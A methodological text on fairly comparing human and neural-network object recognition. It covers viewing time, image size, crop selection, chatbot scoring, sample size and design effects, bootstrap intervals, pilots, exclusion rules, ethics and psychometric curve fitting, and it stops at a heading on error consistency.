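Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people pictures only briefly, to look for an effect that would hardly appear with longer viewing. They calculated changes to photographs that made ten networks mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, and the reverse. Then 38 people saw the pictures for about 63 ms each, followed by ten 20 ms masks, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, the experimenters turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This control pattern had almost the same statistics, but it changed the answers of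 two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

| Choice | People less accurate than on clean pictures | People less accurate than with the upside-down pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

If the direction of the pattern made no difference, about half the people would fall into the last column by chance. The actual shares are modestly higher, and the average over all trials was also in the same direction in each group. Another test supports the result. When the picture showed something else, such as an airplane, and people still had to answer "cat" or "dog", they chose the label the pattern favoured more than half the time.

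Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They have less evidence for this, mainly printed examples and a follow-up email survey of 13 participants. If they are right, tests with the same pictures would show that people share the networks' weakness when they see the pictures for 63 ms, but not when they have unlimited time.

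*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) varied how long people saw each picture. The pictures were renderings of 3D models of 51 objects, upright and rotated, on a blank background. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms, followed by half a second of flickering noise, and then chose between two labels. All 24 later repeated the task with no time limit and took two seconds on average. Five image-recognition networks did the same two-label task and scored 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones.

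| Viewing time | People, upright | People, rotated | Networks minus people, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | −2.7 points |
| 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | −21.3 points |
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% | −31.8 points |

The same networks are either about as good as people or more than 30 points worse, depending on the viewing conditions. The comparison between 40 and 150 ms is cleaner because only the viewing time changed. In the unlimited round, the labels were visible alongside the picture, no noise followed it, and people had already seen it once. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier viewing made little difference, since the task was very easy by then.

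Extra time may help less with blur or noise than with rotation, because blur and noise mostly affect detail, while rotation changes an object's whole visible shape. Still, the experiment limits what we can conclude from comparing models with people who see an image for only 200 ms. Geirhos and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that the best models matched or beat people on most kinds of distortion, showed people each image for 200 ms and accept that people might do better with more time. A short display is suitable for comparing people with a single pass through a network, but an experimenter who claims that people cannot recognise a picture at all has to let them look for as long as they want.

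### Picture size, practice and effort

In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw pictures 256 pixels wide, while the networks received pictures 224 pixels wide. Cropping the centre of the larger picture, as the team did in 2017, gives the network only 77% of the area and may cut off part of the object. In 2021 the team showed people the 224-pixel version too. The screen was now 107 cm away, so the smaller picture still filled 3 degrees of the visual field, about two finger-widths at arm's length.

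The visual angle matters because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. A picture 3 degrees wide fits inside that region. Elsayed and colleagues used pictures 14 degrees wide, so they added a layer to their networks that blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does. In an online study, people sit at different distances from different screens, and someone who leans back sees less of any fine noise. An experimenter can ask for a fixed zoom setting but has little control over viewing distance.

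Practice mostly helps people. In the 2021 study, every observer did 320 practice trials, in which the correct icon lit up and a beep marked mistakes. The practice pictures were undistorted and did not appear again, and the feedback stopped when the experiment began, so observers could learn where the icons were without training on the distortions. People also learn without feedback. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people matched labels to eight pictures that looked like television static, and accuracy rose with trial number (a correlation of 0.79 over the eight trials). Showing pictures in random order keeps such learning from hiding part of the distortion's effect on people, as it would if all the heavily distorted pictures came last.

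People also get tired or bored when they repeat a task, and algorithms don't. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* advises experimenters to plan for such differences. After each block of trials, the Tübingen observers saw their average score and could rest. In 2021 they also earned up to €15 for accuracy, plus €10 an hour. Zhou and Firestone, who could not watch their participants, excluded anyone whose median response took less than a second.

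Some human errors have nothing to do with vision. In the 2018 experiments, observers failed to click in time on 1.91% of trials, and the scoring counted these as mistakes, whereas networks always give an answer. Ollikka and colleagues attributed most of the few human errors on upright objects to pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a label, and such errors could account for the networks' 1.6-point lead on those images. Gaps of one or two points on easy images are therefore weak evidence of a difference in recognition.

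### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives a general account of these problems. The paper distinguishes performance, which is what a person, animal or machine does in a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or ability. A baby who drops a toy seems not to know that unsupported objects fall, but the baby may only lack control of its hands. When psychologists measured how long babies looked at things, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, as if surprised.

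Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fairer: put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, or fit the task to each separately. Elsayed and colleagues did the first when they added blur to their networks, and Zhou and Firestone did the second when they gave people a fixed list of labels.

This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, since there is always some limit to blame. Researchers can guard against this by naming the limit, removing it and testing again. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose vocal tract could not produce English speech. He was taught sign language instead and still did not learn grammar, which makes a real lack of ability much more likely.

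What counts as a mere limit also depends on the question. In the pet test, not knowing a breed's name is a mere limit if the question is whether people can see the difference between breeds, but knowing the name is part of the ability if the question is whether they can identify breeds. Similarly, further training on a distortion changes the network, so good results afterwards don't show that it could recognise such pictures all along.

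### How the choice of crops created a difference

The way an experimenter selects pictures can also give people and machines different tasks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) examined a 2016 study by Ullman, Assif and colleagues, who cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of their human observers failed to name the object. They then compared the smallest crop that people could still recognise with the slightly smaller version that they could not. Between the two, human accuracy fell by 0.71 on average, while the accuracy of computer vision models fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features critical for recognition that the models lack.

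But human answers had determined where each search stopped, so a sharp human drop was guaranteed. A model may lose the object at an earlier or later crop, and then nothing much happens between the two that people found decisive. Funke and colleagues therefore ran the search with a network, BagNet-33, which uses only small patches of a picture:

1. Check that the network gives the correct class a probability above 0.5 for the whole picture.
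2. Make several smaller or coarser versions, and keep the one with the highest probability.
3. Repeat until every new version falls below 0.5.
4. Subtract the highest probability among these failed versions from the probability of the last successful one.

The average drop was 0.99, so the network also goes from success to failure over a small change, but at different crops than people do. Funke and colleagues also cite a study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix in which a machine chose the crops. In that study, the machine's drop was moderately high and the human drop was low.

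The 0.99 and 0.71 figures measure different things, so they do not show that the network is more sensitive than people. The 0.99 is a fall in one network's stated probability, which can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The 0.71 is a fall in the share of people who answered correctly, and people do not all fail at the same crop. The experiment does show that the original contrast, 0.71 against 0.14, depended heavily on who had selected the crops.

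The same problem affects whole pictures. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of their rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong. Their five test networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right. People with unlimited time were close to 100% on both. The networks therefore trailed people by about 45 points on the first group and 20 on the second, so only the overall direction of the gap doesn't depend on how the pictures were selected. If a study needs hard cases, it can include some that people find hard and some that models find hard, and report them separately.

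### Extra choices with chatbots

A chatbot that accepts images answers in free text, so the experimenter has to turn the exchange into a forced choice. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a finding by Hu and Frank that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model can do. A chatbot may recognise the object and still be marked wrong because it ignored the required format.

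Ollikka and colleagues asked each chatbot what was in the image, listed two labels as A and B, and told it to choose one in a word or two. They counted any other answer as wrong. On rotated objects, the 2024 chatbots scored between 45.8% (Claude 3 Opus) and 97.7% (Gemini 1.5 Flash). Guessing would average 50%, and with 96 pictures, 45.8% is well within chance variation of that. Answers outside the two labels could also have lowered the score, so it helps to report them separately. Rewording the prompt and swapping the order of the labels would show how much scores depend on the wording and the order.

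The comparison also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Gemini returned a safety error for a few pictures, and Ollikka and colleagues left those out, whereas the Tübingen protocol counts a person's missed trial as an error. If a chatbot refuses 10 of 100 pictures and gets 85 of the other 90 right, its accuracy is 94% if refusals are excluded and 85% if they count as errors. The simplest solution is to report both figures, particularly if refusals become more common as the distortion gets stronger.

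Many chatbots can give different answers when shown the same picture more than once. One answer per picture corresponds to one trial by one person. The majority of ten answers is more like a vote among people, and votes tend to be more accurate than individuals. In the pet test with two examples per breed, individuals averaged 75.7%, but the most common human answer was right 85.0% of the time. Comparing a chatbot's majority answer with the average individual would therefore favour the chatbot. Each picture should also go into a new conversation, so that earlier pictures and answers can't serve as practice.

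The experimenter may not control the size of the picture that reaches the chatbot's image encoder. Shrinking the picture averages away some of the noise, so the experimenter should submit it at a size that the service does not change, if the documentation gives one. Viewing time is also hard to match. Ollikka and colleagues note that a chatbot, like a person, can consider the picture in light of the two labels, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. A chatbot that reasons at length before answering is a poor match for a person who sees the picture for 40 ms, so it is more sensible to compare it with people who have unlimited viewing time.

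### When equal conditions are the wrong aim

Equalising the task makes sense if the aim is to compare how people and models recognise things, but it may not matter to someone deciding whether to use a system. Drivers do not see road signs for 200 ms followed by a mask, and a car's camera has to work at its actual resolution. If poor resolution causes the system to misread a sign, the misreading is just as dangerous as one with a deeper cause. Firestone separates the question of whether a machine processes information as humans do from the engineering goal of building a machine that works. Zhou and Firestone stress that adversarial images remain dangerous in practice even though people can often guess the machine's answer.

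For a deployed system, the useful gap between human and model performance is the one under working conditions, with the real camera, the real time limit and people trained for the job. A website that relies on image puzzles should give its human testers as much time as its visitors get, and let the bot retry as often as the site allows. A gap measured this way applies only to those conditions. A better camera or a stricter time limit can change it, and the size of the change can't be worked out from the figure alone. Also testing people and the model on some of the same pictures under matched conditions helps to show whether a new camera would be enough or whether the model itself has to improve.

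## How many observers and trials, and what a small pilot can show

A report needs to give the number of people, the number of images, and the number of judgements per condition (one distortion at one level), because the total number of answers does not determine any of these. A total of 1,000 answers could come from 1,000 people giving one answer each or from five people giving 200 answers each. All 1,000 may concern the same 20 pictures, and if they are spread evenly over 50 conditions, each condition has only 20 answers. The number of people limits how far a result applies to other people, and the number of images limits how far it applies to other images. The number of judgements per condition determines how precisely the experimenter knows each point on the human psychometric curve.

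### The uncertainty in one accuracy figure

Suppose people give 20 answers in one condition and 10 are right. The observed accuracy is 50%, but another 20 answers could easily have produced 40% or 60%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated studies. With p̂ as the observed accuracy and n as the number of answers, the usual textbook formula is

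p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula works badly in small samples. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) calculates that with 20 observations, the interval contains the true value only 85.1% of the time on average, and much less often when that value is near 0 or 1. Adding observations does not always help. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true value is 0.5, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 observations, but only 91.9% of the time with 40.

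For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative of it. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Ten right out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.70, so 20 answers per condition are too few to tell whether people recognise a third of the pictures or two thirds. If all 20 answers are wrong, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.16, whereas the textbook formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that nobody can ever recognise such a picture.

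Model accuracy is also uncertain if the claim extends beyond the pictures tested. A model that labels 30 of 50 pictures correctly has a Wilson interval from about 46% to 72%. Narrowing that interval requires more pictures, not more observers.

### Few observers with many trials

Vision scientists often publish results from two or three people, some of them members of the laboratory. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend this tradition. Each person does enough trials for the experimenter to measure the effect in that person alone, so each additional person replicates the whole experiment. Practice makes people less variable, and experimenters often adjust the stimuli so that everyone starts from the same level of performance.

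Smith and Little support their case with a simulation of four people who each contribute 400 response times per condition. Some had a particular effect and others did not. Testing each person separately detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A test on the group's averages did about as well only when all four people had the effect, and otherwise its success rate fell to about 30%. But Smith and Little deliberately used the simplest group test and a population with two distinct kinds of people. A statistical model that estimates individual and group effects together would probably have done better. The simulation supports measuring each person thoroughly, but it doesn't show that three people are enough for every question.

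Smith and Little recommend testing more people when the aim is to estimate a population average, or when each person can supply only limited data. The first condition usually applies to A_human, which is normally meant as an average for people in general. If five thoroughly tested people all recognise most pictures at a noise level where a network is at chance, that is good evidence that human vision can do something the network can't, but much weaker evidence that the average gap in the population is 40 percentage points rather than 30.

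A Tübingen session of 1,280 trials, divided among eight distortion levels, gives 160 answers per person at each level. For someone who gets half of them right, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 58%, narrow enough to compare that person with a model. Other researchers can also use the data to study new questions. For example, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalysed the roughly 83,000 answers from the 2018 experiments.

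Testing five people on a few trials per condition is a different design from testing five people on many. Borji's pilot has 12 to 23 judgements at each level of alteration, or between two and five per person. If someone gets two out of four right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 15% to 85%. That is too wide to treat each person's results as a separate replication, and five people are too few to describe a population.

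### How many judgements a comparison needs

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Experimenters usually aim for 80%, with a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. For two true accuracies p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is

n = [ 1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

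The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For accuracies of 60% and 50%, the numerator is about 3.87 and the denominator is 0.01, so each condition needs about 387 judgements.

| True accuracies | Independent judgements per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | about 20 |
| 70% and 50% | about 93 |
| 60% and 50% | about 387 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |

Halving the difference a study aims to detect roughly quadruples the number of judgements required, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. A study with too few judgements will usually miss the effect. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* explains that when such a study does find the effect, it is because the sample happened to make the effect look considerably larger than it is.

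Researchers can choose a sample size to reach a desired accuracy of the estimate instead of a desired statistical power. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists this as one of six approaches. It often suits a study of the human–model gap better, because readers want to know how big the gap is as well as whether it exists. Estimating a human accuracy near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent judgements.

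### Answers from the same person

The word "independent" matters in these calculations. Some people are better at the task than others, so 50 answers from one person contain less information about people in general than one answer each from 50 people. The design effect measures the loss. If each person gives m answers in a condition, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between people. With r = 0.05 and an average accuracy of 50%, people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is not extreme. With m = 50, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the experimenter needs about 1,335 judgements in each condition instead of 387, which means 27 people instead of eight.

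Extra trials from the same people help less and less. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, five people giving 50 answers each provide as much information as 250/(1 + 49 × 0.05) = 250/3.45, or about 72, independent answers. However many trials they do, five people can never provide more information than 5/0.05 = 100 independent answers.

The full design effect applies when different people do the two conditions. If everyone does both, a person's general ability at the task affects accuracy in both and cancels in the difference between them. This removes part of the variation between people, and often most of it, but a distortion may still affect some people more than others. The human–model gap at a single distortion level is a model's accuracy minus average human accuracy, so the differences between people remain in full. If the same people do two levels, their general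 ability also cancels in the change in the gap from one level to the other.

Answers to the same image are correlated as well, because some images are harder than others. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of correlation. If every person gives m answers and every image receives k, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

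m · r_person + k · r_image + (1 − r_person − r_image)

If images did not differ, this factor would reduce to the design effect above. Suppose that 20 people all label the same 50 pictures, and that differences between people account for 5% of the variation and differences between images for 20%. The factor is then 2.5 + 4 + 0.75 = 7.25, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 138 independent ones. If each person instead labels 50 pictures that nobody else sees, the factor falls to 3.45, and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

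Whichever design the experimenter chooses, the model should label exactly the pictures that people saw. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that when two language models answer the same questions, and the same ones tend to be hard for both, the effect of question difficulty largely cancels in the difference between their scores. The same applies to pictures that are hard for both people and the model.

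### Resampling people and images

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without such formulas. The computer draws a new data set at random from the existing one, with replacement, so that some answers appear twice and others not at all. It calculates the accuracy or gap again, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The rule in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) is to resample in the same way as the data were drawn. An experimenter who draws people and images should therefore resample people and images:

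1. From the list of participants, draw as many as the study had, with replacement.
2. Do the same with the list of images.
3. Keep the answers for every drawn combination of person and image. An answer counts six times if its person came up twice and its image three times.
4. Calculate the result, and repeat from the beginning.

Resampling the 1,000 answers individually treats them as independent, which makes the interval about 2.7 times too narrow in the example with 20 people and 50 shared pictures. For resampling both people and pictures, Owen's approximation gives a variance factor of 9.25 instead of the true 7.25, so the interval is about 13% too wide. No bootstrap is exactly right for this kind of data, but an interval that is slightly too wide is much safer than one that is far too narrow.

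The bootstrap fails when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If nobody recognised any of 20 pictures, every resample also contains 20 wrong answers, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap is also poor when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because it can only resample the few failures or successes observed.

The bootstrap also fails with very few people. Five people allow only 126 different resamples, and none includes a sixth person, who might have done much worse. Even for well-behaved data, the interval is too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* attributes this mainly to dividing by n instead of n − 1 and ignoring the extra uncertainty from estimating the spread. With five people, these two errors together shrink the interval to about 63% of its proper width.

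Bowyer and colleagues compared methods of calculating intervals for accuracy on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. For independent answers, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian method (one that starts from a range of possible accuracies and updates it with the data) contained the true accuracy about as often as they should, while the bootstrap did so too rarely. For answers in correlated groups, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups did well at every sample size. The simulated data followed the same assumptions as that model, which gave it an advantage, but it is still a sensible choice for a small study, with each person's answers as a group. A cruder option is to divide the number of answers by the design effect before calculating a Wilson interval. If five people each give 20 answers, all wrong, and r is 0.05, this raises the upper limit on accuracy from about 4%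 to 7%.

### What a pilot is for

A pilot is a study that helps to design a later one. Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues, in *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, describe many uses that don't depend on a precise estimate of the effect. Participants can think aloud while they read the instructions, which may reveal that some of them take "keyboard" to mean a piano keyboard. A pilot also helps to set distortion levels that keep accuracy between the floor (near chance) and the ceiling (near 100%), and it shows how long the task takes, how many people drop out and how fast an attentive person can answer.

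A pilot gives a first estimate of how much results vary between people and between images, which the experimenter needs to calculate the design effect. But an estimate of r from five people is very rough, so it is wise to calculate the sample size for several plausible values of r.

Even a small pilot can detect a very large effect. If people get 17 of 20 pictures right at one distortion level and 2 of 20 at another, the Wilson intervals are 64–95% and 3–30%. Correlated answers would widen these intervals somewhat, but no reasonable correction would remove the difference. The pilot would show that people do far worse at the second level, but it would not measure the size of the drop to within 20 points.

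Using the effect size from a pilot to plan the main study is a common mistake. Suppose the true accuracies are 60% and 50%, and a pilot has 20 independent answers per condition. The difference measured in the pilot could fall anywhere from about −21 to +41 points by chance. If it is 20 points, an experimenter who plans for accuracies of 70% and 50% will collect 93 judgements per condition. The main study will then have about 28% power to detect the true difference, instead of the intended 80%. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives a medical example in which a treatment appears to raise survival by four percentage points in a pilot, but the true increase is one point. The main study would need 16 times as many patients as planned.

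A pilot can overestimate or underestimate a difference, but researchers are more likely to go ahead after an overestimate. If a pilot shows a difference of 5 points, the main study would need about 1,560 judgements per condition, so the team may drop the project, while a team that sees 20 points by chance goes ahead. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. In their simulations, main studies planned from small pilots did not reach the intended power, even when every result was published. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, make the more general point that any uncertainty in an earlier result carries over to a power calculation based on it.

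It is better to plan the study to detect the smallest gap that would matter. If a gap of less than 10 points would not change any conclusion, the sample-size calculation should use 10 points, whatever the pilot found.

A pilot can also bias the main study if the experimenter tries many distortions or sets of pictures, keeps the one with the largest gap and doesn't report the others. It is legitimate to set distortion levels by human accuracy, but choosing pictures because people failed on them and the model didn't selects for the gap the study is meant to measure. Seetahul and colleagues recommend reporting how the pilot shaped the design. Pilot answers should stay out of the main analysis unless the plan included them from the start.

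### Laboratory or online

In a laboratory, the experimenter can control the screen, lighting and viewing distance, and can run long sessions with practised observers. Online recruitment can bring in hundreds of people within days, but most will do one short session on their own equipment. The laboratory therefore suits a design with few people and many trials, while online recruitment suits estimating a population average. Neither automatically gives a representative sample, since students and online panel members both differ from the general public.

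Brief displays are harder to control online. Many screens draw a new frame every 17 milliseconds, so a picture shown for 63 milliseconds lasts about four frames, and if a busy computer misses one, the viewing time changes by a quarter. A study with unlimited viewing time avoids this problem. Seetahul and colleagues suggest piloting the same task in the laboratory and online, and on phones and desktop computers, to find systematic differences. They warn against banning phones just because phone users gave noisier answers in a small pilot, because that difference may be due to chance.

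A participant who has forgotten their glasses sees every image with extra blur. In a laboratory, the experimenter can detect this with an eye chart placed at the viewing distance used in the experiment. Online, the experimenter can ask participants whether they are wearing the glasses they need and ask them to read a line of small letters, though the letters' apparent size depends on the screen and the viewing distance.

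Observers' colour vision needs a separate check if colour helps to identify the objects. About one in twelve men of northern European descent has some red–green colour deficiency. The usual test shows numbers made of coloured dots, which people with the deficiency can't read. Uncalibrated screens make online versions unreliable, so failing one suggests a deficiency but doesn't confirm it. Greyscale pictures avoid the problem. Whether to exclude people with a deficiency depends on what the study claims, because an average for the general public should include them.

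### Attention checks and exclusion rules

A few inattentive participants can noticeably change the gap between human and model accuracy. Suppose attentive people score 80% on a task with 16 labels, but one participant in ten clicks at random. The random clicking alone lowers measured human accuracy to about 73%, which shifts the gap 7 points in the model's favor.

Experimenters can look for answers that come too fast, repeated use of the same label, or mistakes on instructions such as "click on the clock". They should fix the thresholds before seeing the main data. Otherwise they can, even unintentionally, choose the rule that produces the gap they expected. The written plan should state how many failures lead to exclusion, whether the rule removes a single trial or the whole person, and whether a replacement will be recruited. Reporting the gap with and without the excluded people lets readers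 judge how much it depends on the rule.

Using accuracy on undistorted pictures as an attention check requires no extra trials, but it can also remove attentive participants who are less able. This favors humans in the comparison if the models aren't screened the same way. Suppose half the participants score 90% on undistorted pictures and 60% on distorted ones, and the other half score 70% and 40%. Their overall accuracy on distorted pictures is 50%, so a model with 55% is 5 points ahead. A rule that requires 80% on undistorted pictures removes nearly all of the weaker group if there are many such trials. Human accuracy on distorted pictures then rises to almost 60%, which puts the model about 5 points behind.

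Strict screening inflates the baseline if the same pictures are used to screen people and to measure their baseline accuracy, even when everyone is equally able. Suppose each person has a true accuracy of 85% and sees ten undistorted pictures. Requiring at least eight correct answers excludes 18% of people by chance, and the rest average 89% on those pictures. The distortion then seems to lower accuracy by 4 percentage points more than it does.

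A low threshold does much less harm than a high one. With eight undistorted pictures and ten labels, requiring at least five correct answers excludes almost everyone who guesses at random, but only about 2% of people whose true accuracy is 85%. Borji set a similar threshold of 55%, and all five participants passed, so the rule could not have changed the pilot's result. It is safest to screen participants with a few separate, extremely easy pictures and use the baseline trials only for measurement.

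### Consent, pay and ethics review

A study in which people label pictures is research on people, even though it carries little risk. Universities generally require an ethics committee to approve it, or confirm that it is exempt, before recruitment begins, and many journals ask for proof. Researchers at a company without a committee can use an independent one. The application should cover the pilot too, because its participants have the same rights.

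Before they agree, participants need to know what they will do, how long it will take, what data the experimenter will keep and that they can stop at any time. The consent form should cover any plan to publish individual answers, which other researchers need in order to resample by person. It should also warn of anything that could cause harm, such as upsetting photographs or rapidly flickering masks, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Colour-vision test results are health information, so researchers should store them without names.

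Pay should reflect how long the task takes, which the experimenter can measure in the pilot. If the experimenter budgets for 20 minutes and most people need 30, a promised €12 an hour becomes €8. A bonus for accuracy can encourage effort, but people with poorer eyesight will earn less from it, so the basic rate has to be fair without it. Excluding someone's answers from the analysis doesn't justify withholding payment, because they may have tried hard and still failed on heavily blurred pictures.

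## Measuring the gap: accuracy curves and agreement on errors

The experimenter can measure the human–model gap by comparing the psychometric curve for people with the curve for each model. But two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Measures of agreement detect this by comparing the observers' answers picture by picture.

### Fitting a psychometric curve

A fitted curve smooths out chance variation between levels and gives estimates for levels that the experiment did not include. The usual form, as Wichmann and Hill describe it in *The psychometric function I*, is

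ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − l) · F(x)

Here ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer at level x. The guess rate, g, is the chance level in a forced choice. The lapse rate, l, is the rate of errors that have nothing to do with the level, such as those caused by a blink. F describes the effect of the level itself. Wichmann and Hill write F for stimuli that get easier as x grows, so it rises from 0 to 1. For a distortion it has to fall from 1 to 0, and one suitable choice is a Weibull function turned upside down:

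F(x) = exp(−(x/α)^β)

α determines where the curve falls and β how steeply. With 16 labels and a lapse rate of 2%, accuracy starts at 98% and sinks towards 6.25%. The threshold is normally the level at which F is 0.5, which here means an accuracy of about 52%. If α is 0.3 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.3 · √(ln 2), or 0.25.

Comparing thresholds shows how far apart the curves are horizontally, while the gap is the vertical distance between them. In the 2017 noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, VGG-16's accuracy fell to 44% at a noise width of 0.1, and people's fell to about 46% at 0.35. People therefore tolerated roughly three and a half times as much noise for about the same accuracy. Both thresholds are best read at the same fixed accuracy, such as 50%, because the accuracy at which F is 0.5 depends on l. With 16 labels, that accuracy is 48% for an observer who gets 10% of the undistorted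 pictures wrong, and 43% for one who gets 20% wrong.

Setting l to zero can badly distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who chooses between two answers in six blocks of 50 trials and gets the first 49 trials of the easiest block right. If the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong, the fitted slope at the threshold drops from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that reaches 100% makes an error at the easiest level almost impossible, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to account for that one error. Letting l vary gives a slope of 1.062 and an estimated l of 0.014.

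Wichmann and Hill allow l to vary only up to 0.06 because, in their view, an observer who lapses more often needs to be encouraged or replaced. That limit suits experiments on detecting faint patterns, but in object recognition l also includes errors on pictures that are hard to recognize even without distortion. People in the 2017 experiment got 19.5% of the noise-free pictures wrong, so a limit of 0.06 would put the fitted curve well above the data at low noise.

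The data also have to contain information about the lapse rate, l. Prins's *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* challenges the claim that letting the lapse rate vary makes the estimates essentially unbiased wherever the trials fall. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, problems arise whenever few or no trials fall near the top of the curve. Undistorted control pictures supply trials in that region.

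For some models, accuracy doesn't fall smoothly as distortion increases. One family of models, for example, became more accurate as the glass blur setting rose. In such cases, it is better to plot the measured accuracies without a fitted curve.

### Guesses and "cannot tell" answers

The guess correction estimates how often an observer really recognised the picture:

p* = (p − g) / (1 − g)

In the earlier example, people recognise 80% of the pictures, a model recognises 40%, and both guess on the rest. The correction recovers these percentages from their accuracies, whether the list has 16 labels or two. Because it subtracts the same g from both accuracies, it divides the gap between them by 1 − g, which enlarges the gap by about 7% with 16 labels and doubles it with two.

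The correction for guessing assumes that observers either recognise the object or guess blindly. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how neighbouring letters make a letter harder to identify, uses the correction but notes that its usual justification doesn't strictly apply when people identify things. Someone who narrows 16 labels down to "cat" or "dog" and then guesses between them will be right half the time, but their corrected score will be 47%, as if they had recognised almost half the pictures. The report should therefore include the uncorrected accuracies too. Corrected scores below zero should stay as they are, because raising them to zero would inflate the average of observers who are only guessing.

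The scoring rule alone can create a gap if people could answer "cannot tell" and the model could not. Suppose a person recognises 40 of 100 pictures and answers "cannot tell" for the other 60. A model also recognises 40, but has to guess the rest from a list of ten labels and gets 6 right, so it scores 46% and the person scores 40%.

| "Cannot tell" counts as | Person | Model | Model minus person |
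|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| A missing answer | 100% | 46% | −54 points |
| One tenth of a right answer | 46% | 46% | 0 points |

Scoring each "cannot tell" as 1/k, the chance level for k labels, gives the person the average score from blind guessing. Applying the guess correction afterwards gives the same result as an old rule for marking multiple-choice exams, which subtracts W/(k − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong ones.

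People who choose "cannot tell" often have some idea of the answer, though. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a paper on autism questionnaires, describes respondents who can rule out one or two options but remain unsure about the rest. Chance-level credit is therefore a cautious estimate of how they would have scored if forced to choose. If the person in the example would have been right on half of the 60 pictures, the forced-choice accuracy would be 70% and the gap −24 points. A study that has already allowed "cannot tell" can report the gap under both assumptions, but finding out which is closer to the truth requires making people guess.

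### What an average over levels hides

A gap that changes sign can vanish in an average over all levels, as these invented accuracies show.

| Distortion level | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 98% | +8 |
| 1 | 84% | 94% | +10 |
| 2 | 72% | 76% | +4 |
| 3 | 54% | 42% | −12 |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Average | 66% | 66% | 0 |

The average gap is zero, although the model and people differ at every level. This average also depends on which levels the experimenter included. Without level 4, the model would be 2.5 points ahead on average, and adding an even stronger level would put people ahead.

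Averaging the absolute gaps gives 8.8 points here, which does reveal a difference. But chance variation inflates this average, so it would be above zero even for two identical observers. The whole curve, with an interval at each level, is more informative than either average. If a benchmark needs one number, its designers should choose the levels and their weights before seeing the results.

### Error consistency

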